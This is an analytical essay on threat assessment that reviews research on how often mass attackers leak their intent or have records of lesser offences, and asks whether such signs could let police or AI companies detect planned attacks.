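# Leaked Intent and Earlier Offending as Ways to Detect Mass Attackers

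## What are threat assessment, leakage and escalation?

Threat assessment means identifying people whose behaviour causes concern, judging the risk they pose and acting to reduce it. The US Secret Service, the agency that guards the president, developed it in the 1990s to prevent assassinations. Schools, employers and police forces have since adopted it to try to prevent mass attacks, meaning attacks that harm several people in a public or semi-public place. Assassinations and mass attacks are both forms of targeted violence, in which the attacker chooses a target, or a type of target, beforehand. Reddy (2001), a Secret Service researcher, used the term "targeted violence" to distinguish planned school attacks from more common school violence.

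Choosing a target beforehand usually takes time, during which the attacker may confide in someone, frighten someone or break the law. Threat assessment depends on other people noticing such behavior.

### From profiles to behaviour

Police mostly investigate crimes that have already happened. Robert Fein, Bryan Vossekuil and Gwen Holden observed in *Threat Assessment* (1995) that an officer's powers and methods are much less clear when a crime only might happen. Fein was a psychologist at the Secret Service, and Vossekuil became a senior agent in its intelligence division. *Threat Assessment* opens with the case of John Salvi, who joined a protest outside a Massachusetts abortion doctor's home in April 1993 and called the killer of another such doctor a hero. He alarmed the woman leading the protest, who alerted a police officer. In December 1994, according to prosecutors, Salvi opened fire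 at two clinics in the same town, killing two people and wounding five.

She did not remember Salvi threatening to attack anyone. Fein and colleagues distinguished between making a threat and posing one, a distinction the field still relies on. A person makes a threat by expressing it, perhaps only to vent or to frighten. A person poses a threat by moving towards an attack that they intend and are able to carry out. Some people do both, but many only make threats, and some pose a threat without ever making one.

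The evidence for this came from the Exceptional Case Study Project, which the Secret Service ran from 1992 to 1997 with the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) gives the fullest account of its methods. The researchers tried to cover everyone known to have attacked a prominent public figure, or approached one in order to attack, in the United States between 1949 and 1996. They found 83 people and 74 incidents. Forty-three of the 83 had attacked, and the rest were "near-lethal approachers", who got close but did not attack. Sixty-seven had acted alone. The president was the target in 25 incidents, and film stars, athletes and other celebrities in 14. The researchers collected criminal, court, medical and social-service records on each person. They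 also interviewed 24 of them about how the idea had formed, how they had chosen a target and planned, and whom they had told.

The project began partly as a search for common traits, but it didn't find them. The subjects were men and women aged from 16 to 73, and almost half had been to college. Few had been arrested for violent crimes. Many had been in contact with mental health services, but serious mental illness seldom caused the attack, and most of the seriously ill subjects were still able to plan. Fein said in KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011) that a primarily political motive was very rare, though some attackers presented their motives as political. One man jailed for trying to kill his target would happily have voted for him if he had been free. Several who wanted fame had considered attacking a governor or a member of Congress before choosing the president, who would bring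 more attention.

The subjects resembled each other in their conduct. They chose a target, found out where that person would be, got a weapon, looked at the security and made a plan. Most did several of these things, but few did all of them. Fein and Vossekuil's *Assassination in the United States* (1999) concluded that every attack or near-attack was the end of an understandable, and often discernible, process of thought and action. But the researchers reconstructed that process afterwards, knowing how each case ended and working from prison interviews and complete files, so their conclusion does not show that anyone around the attacker could have recognised the process at the time.

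None of the 43 attackers had sent a direct threat to the target beforehand, and fewer than a tenth of all 83 subjects had sent one to the target or the police. An agency that waited for threatening letters would have missed nearly all of these subjects. Yet about two-thirds had said or written something suggesting that they were considering an attack, whether to relatives, friends or colleagues or in a private journal. People who repeat the finding about threats often leave out Fein and Vossekuil's caution that a prompt police response may have stopped some people who did make threats, and that anyone stopped early enough never enters a sample of attackers.

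The method that came out of this work has three stages, which Fein and colleagues called identification, assessment and management. Management can mean prosecution, treatment, help from relatives or anything else that leads the person away from seeing violence as a solution. Management can also backfire. Someone who has written a celebrity a single love letter may lose interest if left alone but grow more attached after an investigator visits, and a suicidal stalker may take such a visit as a sign that time is running out.

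In 1998 the Secret Service founded its National Threat Assessment Center to give guidance on threat assessment. In 2000 Congress authorised the centre to do research, train others and advise on cases. After the Columbine High School shooting of 1999, the agency also studied school attackers. The U.S. Secret Service's *Threat Assessment in Schools* took a process built to protect presidents and adapted it for teachers and local police.

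The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) states that most people who show worrying behaviour never attack, that no profile of an attacker exists and that the behaviours cannot predict violence. It describes the aim as early intervention. But a threat assessment team has limited hours and has to choose whom to investigate, and that choice is a forecast of who is more dangerous, even if the team doesn't call it one.

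### Leakage, direct threats and concerning behaviour

The term "leakage" comes from the FBI's work on school shootings. In 1998 the bureau's National Center for the Analysis of Violent Crime began a review that eventually covered 18 school shootings and foiled attempts. In July 1999, three months after Columbine, it brought 160 teachers, clinicians, police officers and prosecutors to a symposium in Leesburg, Virginia, including staff from all 18 schools. *The School Shooter* (O'Toole, 2000) reported the results and defined leakage as a student revealing, on purpose or not, clues to feelings, thoughts, fantasies, attitudes or intentions that may signal a coming act of violence. Such clues could appear in a boast, a poem or a drawing.

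This definition is so broad that even a gloomy poem qualifies. Every school shooter in O'Toole's sample had leaked in this sense, but that finding is weaker than it sounds because many teenagers write gloomy poems. O'Toole warned that checklists of such signs would brand harmless students as dangerous.

In *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, Meloy and O'Toole (2011) narrowed leakage to the communication to a third party of an intent to harm a target. Feelings and fantasies alone no longer counted. Charles Whitman's case fits this definition. In 1966 he told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasised about shooting people from the campus tower with a deer rifle, and five months later he killed 14 people from that tower. The psychiatrist had not reported the remark, and later explained that other students often said similar things.

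Even the narrow definition of leakage can include material that nobody received before the attack. Meloy and O'Toole list diaries among the means of leaking, and they count the tapes and writings that investigators found in the Columbine gunman Eric Harris's bedroom after the shooting. A search could have found these earlier. For detecting attackers, a hidden diary is very different from a message to a friend, and a study that counts them together will overstate how much warning there was.

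Leakage is one of eight "warning behaviours" in Meloy and O'Toole's scheme. A directly communicated threat is another, and it differs from leakage in being made to the target or the police. O'Toole had earlier used "direct threat" to mean a threat in explicit words, as opposed to a veiled or conditional one. A man who tells his brother exactly whom he will shoot has made a direct threat in that earlier sense, but the later scheme would class it as leakage. The scheme also separates leakage from "pathway" behaviour, which is researching, planning and preparing the attack.

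Concerning behaviour, the broadest of these terms, covers any conduct that worries others, or objectively should, whether or not it reveals a plan. The U.S. Secret Service classes threats, harassment and violence as "objectively concerning" behaviour, which calls for an immediate response. It classes odd remarks, growing anger or a sudden change in appearance as "contextually concerning", because an observer needs to know more about the person to judge how significant they are.

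The case of Matti Saari, who killed ten people at his school in Kauhajoki, Finland, in 2008, illustrates the difference between concerning behaviour, leakage and a direct threat. He had posted videos of himself firing a gun at a shooting range, which was concerning behaviour. Police interviewed him because of the videos the day before the attack, but let him keep the gun because he had a licence for it. His leakage was a remark to his half-sister, after an earlier Finnish school shooting, that maybe he should go to his own school and start shooting. She took it for a joke. Meloy and O'Toole record no direct threat to the school or the police.

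### Three claims about escalation

Writers on warning signs often describe attackers as escalating. The U.S. Secret Service writes of behaviours that attackers display "as they escalate toward violence", and O'Toole called the path to violence an evolutionary one with signposts along the way. A reader could take this to mean that attackers have offended before, that their offences grow more serious, or that they commit lesser crimes while preparing. These separate claims need different kinds of evidence.

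Prior offending is any earlier crime, whether or not it was recorded or related to the attack. Researchers can find much of it in police and court files. Escalation is a rise in the seriousness of one person's acts over time, so to establish it a researcher needs the dates of those acts and some way of grading their seriousness. A man convicted of drunk driving at 20 who opens fire in a shop at 45 has offended before, but a single old conviction is not evidence of escalation. A preparatory offence is a lesser crime that someone commits to make an attack possible, such as stealing a gun or dangerous materials. To identify one, a researcher needs evidence of the person's purpose in committing it.

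The purpose of an earlier act can be hard to determine. The U.S. Secret Service describes a man who shot and killed five people at his workplace in February 2019, after learning that he was about to lose his job. Years earlier, he had lied about a felony conviction to buy the handgun. The lie made the attack possible, but nothing in the account suggests that he had an attack in mind when he lied. Preparation can also be legal. Before a man killed five employees of a newspaper in June 2018, he had filmed the building's exits, researched the staff, sold his car, rented another and bought a lifetime chess membership for his years in prison.

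Threat assessors usually use "escalation" to mean movement from a grievance to an idea and from the idea to a plan. O'Toole's signposts were threats, brooding and violent fantasies in conversation, writing or drawing, and most of those are not crimes. The assassination study also offers little support for a pattern of increasingly serious offences, since few of its subjects had been arrested for violence. Meloy and O'Toole come closest to describing such a pattern with "novel aggression", a first act of violence, unrelated to the planned attack, that a person commits to test whether they can go through with the attack. They present it as part of a preliminary typology.

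The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to catch attackers through minor misconduct. A company that bans people for small misuses of its AI system, expecting to find the dangerous ones among them, is assuming that attackers escalate from minor misconduct or commit minor offences while preparing. Evidence that many attackers have old criminal records would not show whether that assumption is correct.

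### The Secret Service study of 2016 to 2020

*Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (January 2023) was the threat assessment centre's most comprehensive study of mass attackers up to that time. Its researchers looked for targeted attacks in public or semi-public places in the United States, from January 2016 to December 2020, that harmed at least three people besides the attacker. They found 173 attacks by 180 attackers, and in 168 of the attacks the attacker acted alone. They counted injuries as well as deaths, from any weapon, so both a stabbing that wounds three people and a shooting that kills twelve qualify. By contrast, the traditional definition of a "public mass shooting" requires four deaths, as Lankford, Adkins and Madfis note in *Are the Deadliest Mass Shootings Preventable?* (2019).

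The Secret Service team used only news coverage and publicly available police and court records. They warn that they may have missed some attacks and that they had little information on a few attackers, especially for 2020, so the published counts probably understate how many of the 180 attackers showed each sign. But hindsight may inflate the counts, because reporters seek out an attacker's neighbours after the killings, and the neighbours then remember his temper.

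The study's percentages are easy to misread. Some are based on all 180 attackers, and others only on those who had already alarmed someone. The study also included only attackers, with no comparison group, so it cannot show what share of ordinary people behave the same way.

### The argument for detection

Lankford and colleagues argue that many public mass shooters identify themselves through leakage, so nobody has to search the population for them. Such a search looks futile, because for every American who commits a public mass shooting, more than a million never will. O'Toole, in LAist's *A former FBI profiler explains how leakage can warn*, extended the idea of leakage from diaries and songs to social media posts. Chatbot conversations are another natural place to look, since a user may confide in the chatbot or ask it for help with a plan, and the company that runs it may be able to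 read the exchange.

The hope that AI companies could find people planning a catastrophe depends on five further premises, all of which must be true.

1. **Most attackers show signs beforehand.** Studies made up entirely of attackers can test this.
2. **The signs are visible to someone, including AI companies.** A remark to a half-sister does not help a company that never sees it, and a sealed diary helps nobody.
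3. **The signs separate attackers from other people.** Whitman's psychiatrist had heard such talk from students before. Testing this premise requires data on people who show the signs and never attack.
4. **Acting on the signs prevents attacks.** Police officers interviewed Saari and left him his gun. An intervention has to change what the person does next, and preferably not for the worse.
5. **What holds for mass attackers holds for catastrophic actors**, meaning people or groups trying to kill thousands or more. All 173 attacks in the Secret Service study killed 513 people between them, so anyone who carries its findings over to a plot on that scale is reasoning a long way beyond the cases.

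## How many mass attackers reveal their intent beforehand?

Nearly half of mass public shooters in the United States told someone beforehand that they meant to do harm, and about a fifth threatened a shooting. These figures come from *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021), which examined the public record on 170 shooters.

One study used the Violence Project's database, which covers 168 shootings between 1966 and 2019 in which the attackers killed at least four people with firearms in a public place. At least three people independently coded each item from diaries, suicide notes, social media posts, court and school records and news coverage. Under a narrow definition of leakage, 79 of the 170 shooters (46.5%) had leaked their intent. Only 35 of the 79 had threatened a shooting, while the other 44 had threatened violence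 in more general terms. So someone had heard or read a threat of a shooting from 21% of all the shooters.

Fifty-two of the 79 leaked their intent in person, ten online and six by telephone or text message. They most often told a co-worker or boss (15 cases) or a wife or girlfriend (14). Five shooters told a bartender or waitress, whereas three told a mental health professional and two told the police.

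### Who leaks, and why

Young attackers leak far more often than older ones. Among shooters aged 20 or under, 18 of 21 had leaked, compared with 61 of the 149 who were older. Of the 13 who attacked a school below college level, 12 had leaked, usually to a peer, a girlfriend or an acquaintance. Some of this difference may come from publicity, since Peterson and colleagues note that school shootings attract more coverage than most, which gives old remarks more chances to surface. But the pattern also appears in FBI case material, which Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) used in *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* to examine 63 people who had opened fire in public places, with no minimum number of deaths. Seven of the eight shooters under 18 had leaked, against 28 of the 55 adults. For a plot by adults, a starting figure somewhere between 40% and 50% is therefore better than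 the very high rates for school shooters.

Peterson and colleagues compared two explanations for why shooters leak their plans. According to the "fame-seeking" model, the shooter wants attention, so leakage should be more common among people who study earlier shootings, write manifestos, dress up for the attack or say that they want to be famous. According to the "cry for help" model, the shooter is desperate and may partly want someone to step in, so leakage should be associated with suicidal feelings, depression and a history of counselling. The researchers tested each model with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of leaking while holding others, such as age and location, constant.

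The cry-for-help model did better. Shooters who had been in counselling had seven times the odds of leaking of those who had not, and shooters who had been suicidal before the attack had 3.7 times the odds of those who had not. Psychosis worked the other way: where it had played a part in the crime, the odds of leaking were about 70% lower. None of the fame-seeking factors had a significant association with leakage. (The published regression table does print an odds ratio of 11.9 for a fame-seeking motive, but that number is identical to the one for age, and the column seems to have slipped by a row. The text of the paper is clear that there was no association.)

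The link between counselling and leaking is less certain than the sevenfold estimate suggests. The plausible range runs from 2 to nearly 25, because only 49 shooters had a known history of counselling, 36 of whom had leaked. The researchers also treated missing information on mental health as a "no". Shooters whom reporters investigated more heavily would therefore tend to be recorded more often as having both had counselling and leaked, and this alone could produce some of the association. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a person who talks about hurting people may end up in counselling because of it.

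The fame-seeking model also remains plausible. Before the statistical adjustment, 27 of the 40 shooters with an interest in past mass violence had leaked their intent, as had 30 of the 46 who had planned extensively. Only 12 shooters in the sample had an identified fame-seeking motive, which is too few to rule much out. A shooter could also want both help and attention.

### Why the estimates differ

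Most other researchers have found higher rates. Lankford and colleagues found the highest in their study of the deadliest shootings. They also summarise three older samples, from Hempel and colleagues (1999), Meloy and colleagues (2001) and Silver, Horgan and Gill (2018).

| Study | Attackers | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 US mass public shooters, 1966–2019 | Intent to do harm, communicated to a third party | 46.5% |
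| Silver and colleagues (FBI) | 63 US active shooters, 2000–2013 | Clues to violent feelings, fantasies or intent | 56% |
| Silver, Horgan and Gill | 115 US public mass murderers, 1990–2014 | Some form of leakage | 58% |
| Meloy and colleagues | 34 adolescent mass murderers, 1958–1999 | Threats of mass murder, in cases with enough information | 58% |
| Hempel and colleagues | 30 adult mass murderers, 1949–1998 | Specific or general threats | 67% |
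| Lankford and colleagues | 15 deadliest US public mass shootings, 1998–2018 | Violent thoughts or intent | 87% |

Estimates vary partly because studies define leakage differently. The FBI team used O'Toole's broad definition, so boasts, artwork and journals could count. Its examples include a shooter who talked to a petrol station clerk about killing "a family" and another who expressed interest in becoming a sniper like a character in a novel. The team excluded threats made to the target from this count and reported them separately. Of the 40 shooters who had a particular target, 22 had threatened or confronted that target, nearly always in person. Sixteen of the 40 had leaked an intent to harm the eventual target.

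Lankford and colleagues describe what they counted in each case, so readers can judge how strict they were. Some entries are unmistakable. For example, the man who attacked a church in Charleston in 2015 had told a friend which kind of church he would attack and why. Others would not meet the narrow definition of leakage. The Binghamton gunman of 2009 had told a co-worker he would like to shoot the president, then said he was joking. The Umpqua Community College gunman had shown his mother videos of killings and praised footage of a murder online. When Lankford and colleagues counted only a specific interest in mass killing, the count fell from 13 of the 15 cases to 12.

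The choice of cases matters more. The FBI team started with 160 shootings and kept the 63 for which it had detailed investigative files. Those 63 had more deaths on average than the 97 left out, and more of them took place in schools or houses of worship. Lankford and colleagues studied only the deadliest attacks. After they removed from the FBI sample the seven cases that might overlap with their own, 52% of the remaining shooters had leaked their intent. Peterson and colleagues likewise found that leakers killed an average of 8.5 people, compared with 6.1 for other shooters. Perhaps deadlier attackers plan for longer and so have more time to talk. But investigators also examine the deadliest attacks most thoroughly, so they may find leaks that would be missed in other cases.

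The Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012 shows how much an investigation can add. According to FBI records, someone had heard the gunman threaten to kill his mother and children at the school, and had reported it. Neither of the two main official reports, from 2013 and 2014, mentioned this, and the FBI did not release it until 2017. Few shootings are investigated for five years. Researchers also treat cases with little information differently. Meloy and colleagues left them out, which raises the rate of leakage, while Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that some of their shooters may have leaked their intent without the public learning of it.

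About half of mass shooters reveal their intent beforehand, by a loose standard. Chance could explain the gap between 46.5% and the FBI's 56%, since the FBI sample had only 63 cases. The similar figures are not independent evidence, though, because the studies often covered the same shootings.

Leakage was also common among the 119 terrorists acting alone whom Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied. In *Identifying risk factors for Jihadist terrorist offenders committing homicide*, 67% of the 21 European offenders in the homicide group had expressed an intention to commit their act, compared with 40% of the other jihadist offenders.

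### The Secret Service's 76%

The U.S. Secret Service study of 180 attackers found that 136 (76%) had alarmed other people, shared concerning communications, or both. This figure covers more than leakage, because it counts an attacker whose relatives feared his temper even if he never spoke of hurting anyone. Among the 125 who alarmed others, the most common reason was their demeanour or mental state (73 attackers), followed by threats and other disturbing communications (61) and physical violence (57).

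Counting only communications lowers the number to 119 of the 180 attackers (66%), which still includes suicidal remarks, hate speech and disturbing drawings. Seventy-six attackers (42%) had threatened, directly or indirectly, to harm someone. This is the study's closest measure to a leakage rate, and it is near the 46.5% that Peterson and colleagues found. The two measures differ slightly, because the 42% includes threats made to a victim's face and threats against people the attacker never attacked.

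Far fewer attackers gave details. Forty-one of the 180 had threatened the person or group they eventually attacked. Of these, 30 said they would kill, 16 said where they would strike and 14 said when. A system that reacted only to a named place would therefore have caught fewer than one attacker in ten. Capellan and Lewandowski (2018), in *Can threat assessment help police prevent mass public shootings*, reviewed 278 American shootings and also concluded that the content of a threat is a problematic basis for judging risk.

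### What appears online, and when

The online figures matter most to a company that can see only what people type, and they are much lower. Of the 180 attackers the Secret Service studied, 42 (23%) had conveyed something concerning online. That count includes suicidal thoughts, hatred of an ethnic group and posts about earlier shootings as well as threats, so the share who revealed an intent to attack online is at most 23%.

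Only ten of the 170 perpetrators (6%) in Peterson and colleagues' sample leaked their intent online, which is probably too low a figure for attackers today. Sixty-nine of the 170 attacked before 1999, when few people had anywhere to post online. The researchers also seem to have recorded only one channel per leaker, since the channel counts add up to exactly 79, the number of leakers. A man who told a friend and also posted online may therefore be counted only under the friend. In nine of Lankford and colleagues' 15 cases, by contrast, the listed leakage includes something online. But those cases are the most thoroughly investigated of all, and many of the posts showed a fascination with killing without disclosing a plan.

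The internet does not seem to have made attackers much more likely to leak their intent. Peterson and colleagues found that 43.5% of shooters up to 1998 did so, compared with 48.5% from 1999 onwards, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Relatives and friends notice far more than institutions do. Of the 136 attackers who had caused concern or made concerning communications, family members had relevant information about 73%, employers about 28% and the police about 24%. Online entities, a category that includes platforms, had relevant information about 7%, or about ten people. All these attackers acted before the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, so the data cannot show how many would have confided in a chatbot.

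Some of these warnings are less useful because they come very early or very late. Of the 119 attackers with concerning communications, 65 made their first more than two years before the attack, when there may have been no plan to discover. Forty-four made their most recent one on the day of the attack. Thirteen signalled that an attack was imminent, in several cases vaguely or only minutes ahead. One told friends online the exact time he would leave home, two and a half hours before he attacked a school. Manifestos also tend to appear late. *Foreshadowing Terror* (2023) reports an average gap of one hour and 43 minutes between posting and attack across 12 attacks by lone terrorists.

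The gunman who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 posted "I'm going in" about five minutes beforehand, which the Secret Service cites as a warning of an imminent attack. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) assessed him against a standard list of 18 indicators and named four warning behaviours that suggested high or imminent risk, but leakage was not among them. Whether or not the post counts as leakage, it gave anyone who saw it almost no time to work out who he was and where he was going.

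## How many have a record of lesser offences?

Of the 180 attackers in the U.S. Secret Service study, 115 (64%) had a criminal history, not counting minor traffic violations. 103 attackers (57%) had been arrested or faced charges for non-violent offences such as theft, drug crimes or trespassing, 68 (38%) for violent ones such as robbery or assault, and 11 (6%) for sex crimes. Some of these records were old, since only 74 attackers (41%) had faced a charge in the five years before the attack, and 35 (19%) in the year before it.

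Official records also omit many offences. Seventy-seven attackers (43%) had committed crimes for which the police never contacted them. Seventy-three (41%) had a history of domestic violence, but only 28 (16%) had faced charges for it. Another 15 had contact with the police over domestic violence but were not charged, or were charged with a different crime. Plea bargains can also hide offences. A doctor who opened fire in 2017 at a hospital where he used to work had once sexually assaulted a woman in the street. He passed the hospital's background check because he had pleaded guilty to a lesser crime, unlawful imprisonment.

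### Compared with other men

Nearly all the attackers were men, and their average age was 34. The 64% rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar men have records, and in the United States many do. *Arrest Prevalence in a National Sample of Adults* (Barnes, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2014) found that 43% of men aged 24 to 34 reported at least one arrest, compared with 17% of women. *Demographic Patterns of Cumulative Arrest Prevalence by Ages 18 and 23* (Brame, Bushway and colleagues, 2014) used a different national survey and, like the Secret Service, left out minor traffic offences. It found that about 38% of white men, 44% of Hispanic men and 49% of Black men had been arrested by the age of 23, or about 40% of all the men who gave enough information.

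So the attackers' rate was about one and a half times that of men in general. A police force that watched every man with an arrest record would watch about two men in five and still miss more than a third of the attackers.

The attackers' circumstances may explain part of even this modest gap. Seventy-three of them were 35 or older and so had had more years in which to be arrested, although 44 were under 25. Race accounts for little of the gap. A third of the attackers were Black, but adjusting Brame and colleagues' figures to match the attackers' racial mix raises the expected rate only from 40% to about 43%. Class and employment matter more. *Early life patterns of criminal legal system involvement* found that 39% of white men whose parents had no education beyond high school had been arrested by age 26, compared with 24% of those with a college-educated parent. In *Barred from Employment*,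 Bushway, Cabreros and colleagues (2022) estimated that 64% of unemployed American men had an arrest record by 35, the same as the attackers' rate. The Secret Service confirmed that a fifth of the attackers were unemployed and a third had jobs, but it could not establish the employment status of the rest.

The comparison is rough because the surveys relied on what men chose to report, while the Secret Service relied on news coverage and public records. Either method could miss arrests.

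Violent charges, which 38% of attackers had, may distinguish them from other men more than an arrest record does, since most people who have been arrested have never been charged with violence. The same may be true of a history of domestic violence, which 41% had. But the surveys' overall rates combine all kinds of arrest, so they can't show how unusual either figure is.

### Catching serious offenders through petty crimes

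Some criminologists think petty crimes can help the police find serious offenders, whether or not most petty offenders are dangerous. Jason Roach and Ken Pease call their approach "self-selection policing". It is based on the observation that people who commit serious crimes also commit minor ones, which are more frequent and easier to detect. A minor offence gives the police a legitimate reason to look more closely at someone, so they need not pick people out by reputation or appearance. According to Forensic Magazine's *Self Selection Policing Opportunities in the Pandemic*, the approach also assumes that police officers overestimate how much criminals specialise, and so miss chances to catch them for other crimes.

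*Those who do big bad things also usually do little bad things* (Roach, 2007) cites two famous serial killers whom police found through minor offences. They caught the "Yorkshire Ripper" because his car had false number plates, and traced the "Son of Sam" because he had parked beside a fire hydrant. The paper also reviews more systematic evidence, including a British study of cars parked illegally in disabled bays. One in five of these cars had a registered keeper who was wanted on a warrant, or had some other feature that would have interested the police at once. In another study, 88% of prolific burglars admitted to stealing from shops, and more than half did so every day.

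Roach's own test took place outside a young offenders' institution in Lancashire, England. In ten operations over 12 months, police searched 617 visitors and 210 vehicles. They found 58 offences, mostly motoring offences and cannabis possession, and made 25 arrests. Other police forces already had warrants out for four of the visitors. Of the 45 offending visitors whose details were complete, 15 had a previous record. Police believed seven of those 15 were still active in crime, and two were on an official list of prolific offenders. One of the two later received three years in prison for burglary and drug offences.

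These results are weaker than they look. About 30% of the visitors who committed an offence had a previous record, but so did 26% of visitors overall. Excluding people with no clear result from the police computer raises the second figure to about two in five. Roach reports a statistically significant difference between the offending visitors and the others, but on these percentages a visitor with cannabis or a faulty car was only slightly more likely to have a record than the average visitor. Roach also chose prison visitors because he expected many of them to be offenders, so the hit rate among ordinary motorists would probably be lower.

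DNA databases provide evidence on a much larger scale. In *First Impressions Count*, Townsley, Smith and Pease (2006) looked at people whose DNA, held on the national database for England and Wales, matched samples from the scenes of serious violent or sexual crimes. In 60% to 84% of cases, depending on which cases they included, the person had been put on the database for theft, a drug offence or something else outside the serious violent and sexual categories. An earlier version of the study, *Using DNA to catch offenders quicker* (2005), also found a significant link between giving a sample after a drug offence and later committing murder. New York decided in 2006 to add petty theft to the offences that qualify for DNA collection. Supporters of a State Senate bill to collect more samples credited that change with solving almost 1,000 crimes, including 53 homicides and 223 rapes.

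Many murderers and rapists had been caught for something smaller first, so petty and grave crime are linked. But this evidence comes from looking back at the records of people who committed grave crimes, so it can't show what share of thieves go on to kill, and Roach warns that minor offenders commit most minor offences. The DNA samples also come only from people who were already on the database, so they can't show how many serious offenders had no earlier record.

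Self-selection is also harder to apply to mass attackers, because it works best when the police can look someone up and find a warrant, a string of convictions or a match to an old crime scene. Both serial killers had already killed when a minor offence exposed them. Most people planning a first mass attack have no comparable crime on file, so stopping them for a minor offence helps only if the officer happens to find signs of the plan. Roach mentions that police stopped the Madrid car bombers for a traffic offence but did not find the bomb in the boot.

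### Do the offences grow more serious?

The evidence for self-selection fits poorly with the idea of escalation. A burglar who steals from shops every day commits small and larger crimes in the same period, so his shoplifting is not an early step towards burglary. Townsley and colleagues found that offenders were versatile, which they note agrees with most research on criminal careers.

The best-known study in that field, *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (Wolfgang, Figlio and Sellin, 1972), followed nearly 10,000 boys in Philadelphia up to the age of 18. About a third had a recorded police contact for an offence, and nearly half of those had only one. Just 6% of all the boys accounted for more than half of the recorded offences. But the type of a boy's latest offence was a poor predictor of the type he would commit next. This is evidence that some people offend far more than others, but much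 weaker evidence that offenders in general progress from petty crime to serious violence.

For mass attackers, the Secret Service published only totals, not the order of each person's offences, so only rough checks are possible. At least 56 of the 180 attackers had faced both violent and non-violent charges, and they could fit the pattern if the non-violent charges came first. The other 124 or fewer are harder to fit. Of the 180, 112 had either no record or a record of only non-violent offences, so their records show no lesser violence before the mass attack.

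The dates of the charges do not suggest steady escalation either. Of the 115 attackers with a criminal history, 41 had faced no charge in the five years before the attack, and 80 had faced none in the last year. Their violence may have escalated more gradually than these records suggest, because so much of it never reached a court. A man may have beaten his partner more and more severely without ever being charged, so his family could have seen an escalation that was missing from his criminal record.

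It is extremely rare for a petty offender to become a mass attacker, however common a record is among attackers. Tens of millions of American men have an arrest record, while the Secret Service found 115 attackers with a criminal history in five years.

### Crimes committed in preparation

Preparatory offences are more closely connected to an attack than old convictions are. The most detailed evidence on them comes from research on terrorism. *Pre-Incident Indicators of Terrorist Incidents* (Smith, Damphousse and Roberts, 2006) studied terrorist groups in the United States between 1980 and 2002. On average, planning for a particular attack began two to three months beforehand, and there were about two and a half known acts of planning or preparation per incident.

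Many of these acts were legal. According to *Terrorism Databases for Analysis*, a National Institute of Justice summary, the most common were meetings, phone calls, buying supplies and banking. The banking category includes everything from ordinary withdrawals to bank robbery, so a count of "preparatory acts" is a poor measure of preparatory crime.

The amount of preparation varied greatly between groups. In *A Look at Terrorist Behavior*, Smith (2008) reports that ten attacks by international groups involved 93 preparatory acts, or about nine per attack. Fourteen right-wing attacks involved 55, about four each, and 29 environmental attacks involved 80, fewer than three each. International terrorists had an average planning cycle of 92 days, compared with 14 for environmental terrorists. One environmental group, "The Family", carried out 85% of its known preparations within six days of an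 attack. These preparations were mostly inspecting the target, buying bomb-making items from local shops and choosing a place nearby to assemble the device.

Terrorists also seem to have been careful about their more conspicuous crimes. They did most of their preparation near home but committed robberies, burglaries and thefts an average of 429 miles away. Smith interprets this as an attempt to keep police attention away from the group and its target. Police might therefore investigate a robbery thoroughly without learning about a bombing planned in another state.

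Most of the researchers' cases came from people indicted after FBI terrorism investigations. Investigators had examined their lives in detail but could document only a few acts for a typical attack. Mass attackers would probably leave less to find. Nearly all of those in the Secret Service study acted alone, with no group to finance or coordinate. Smith found much less preparatory crime among right-wing and single-issue terrorists, and suggests this was because they more often acted alone.

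The crime that a lone attacker is most likely to need to commit beforehand is getting a gun illegally. In 29 of the 126 gun attacks (23%), at least one attacker had acquired a firearm illegally. Nine had stolen theirs. In another case, a man with convictions for felonies and domestic violence threatened a former girlfriend until she bought him a pistol and a rifle, which he used about six months later to kill three people. The Secret Service does not establish how many of these attackers already had an attack in mind when they got their guns. In most of the gun attacks, it found no illegal purchase or theft that the police could have discovered.

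### The $57 fraud

One case from the Secret Service study seems at first to show how a petty crime could have exposed an attacker. In November 2020, a 23-year-old man used another person's account to order $57 worth of food from a fast food restaurant. The account's owner, who lived in another state, rang the restaurant to complain. Employees used the transaction records to identify the man's vehicle and gave its number plate to the police, who arrested him that night. He posted $150 bail the next day.

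Three days after the fraud, he parked a rental truck at the same restaurant and set fire to it. He threw what appeared to be explosives into the outdoor eating area. Then, wearing military gear, he went inside and opened fire, killing two employees and injuring two other people.

The Secret Service classes the arrest as related to the attack but does not explain how. The man may have been using the order to look over his target, in which case the fraud was a preparatory offence. Or he may have been stealing food with no plan to attack, and later attacked the restaurant because its staff had reported him. The timing fits the second explanation well, though the published account gives no motive. If that explanation is correct, the arrest helped to create the grievance, and the fraud was neither preparation nor a step in a long escalation.

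What the police could have learned depends on when he began to prepare. If he already had the gun and the apparent explosives on the night of his arrest, a search of his home might have found them, but a $57 food fraud is a weak reason to search for weapons. If he gathered them after his release, there was nothing to find. Officers could have asked whether he owned guns and how he felt about the restaurant, and a court could have ordered him to stay away from it. But they would have needed some reason to do so over a stolen meal, and the account mentions no threat to the staff.

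Another arrest gave the authorities much more useful information. In May 2017, a man invited a notary to his home, grabbed him by the neck, pointed a kitchen knife at him and accused him of stealing his identity. Police arrested the man for menacing and criminal possession of a weapon. The next day he pleaded guilty to harassment, received a fine and went free. A week after the arrest he drove onto a crowded pavement, killing one person and injuring 18. The court had treated this offence as minor too, but it involved violence, a weapon and what looked like a paranoid belief, which would have given a threat assessor good reason to follow it up.

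### Petty misuse of AI systems

A company that bans someone for using its chatbot to commit fraud is in a similar position to the restaurant. It knows that a customer has cheated, and it may know little else. Self-selection policing offers a useful model, because a small violation could justify a closer look at the user's other conversations, much as a faulty brake light justifies a check for warrants. The company will find a plan for an attack only if the user has discussed it in those conversations.

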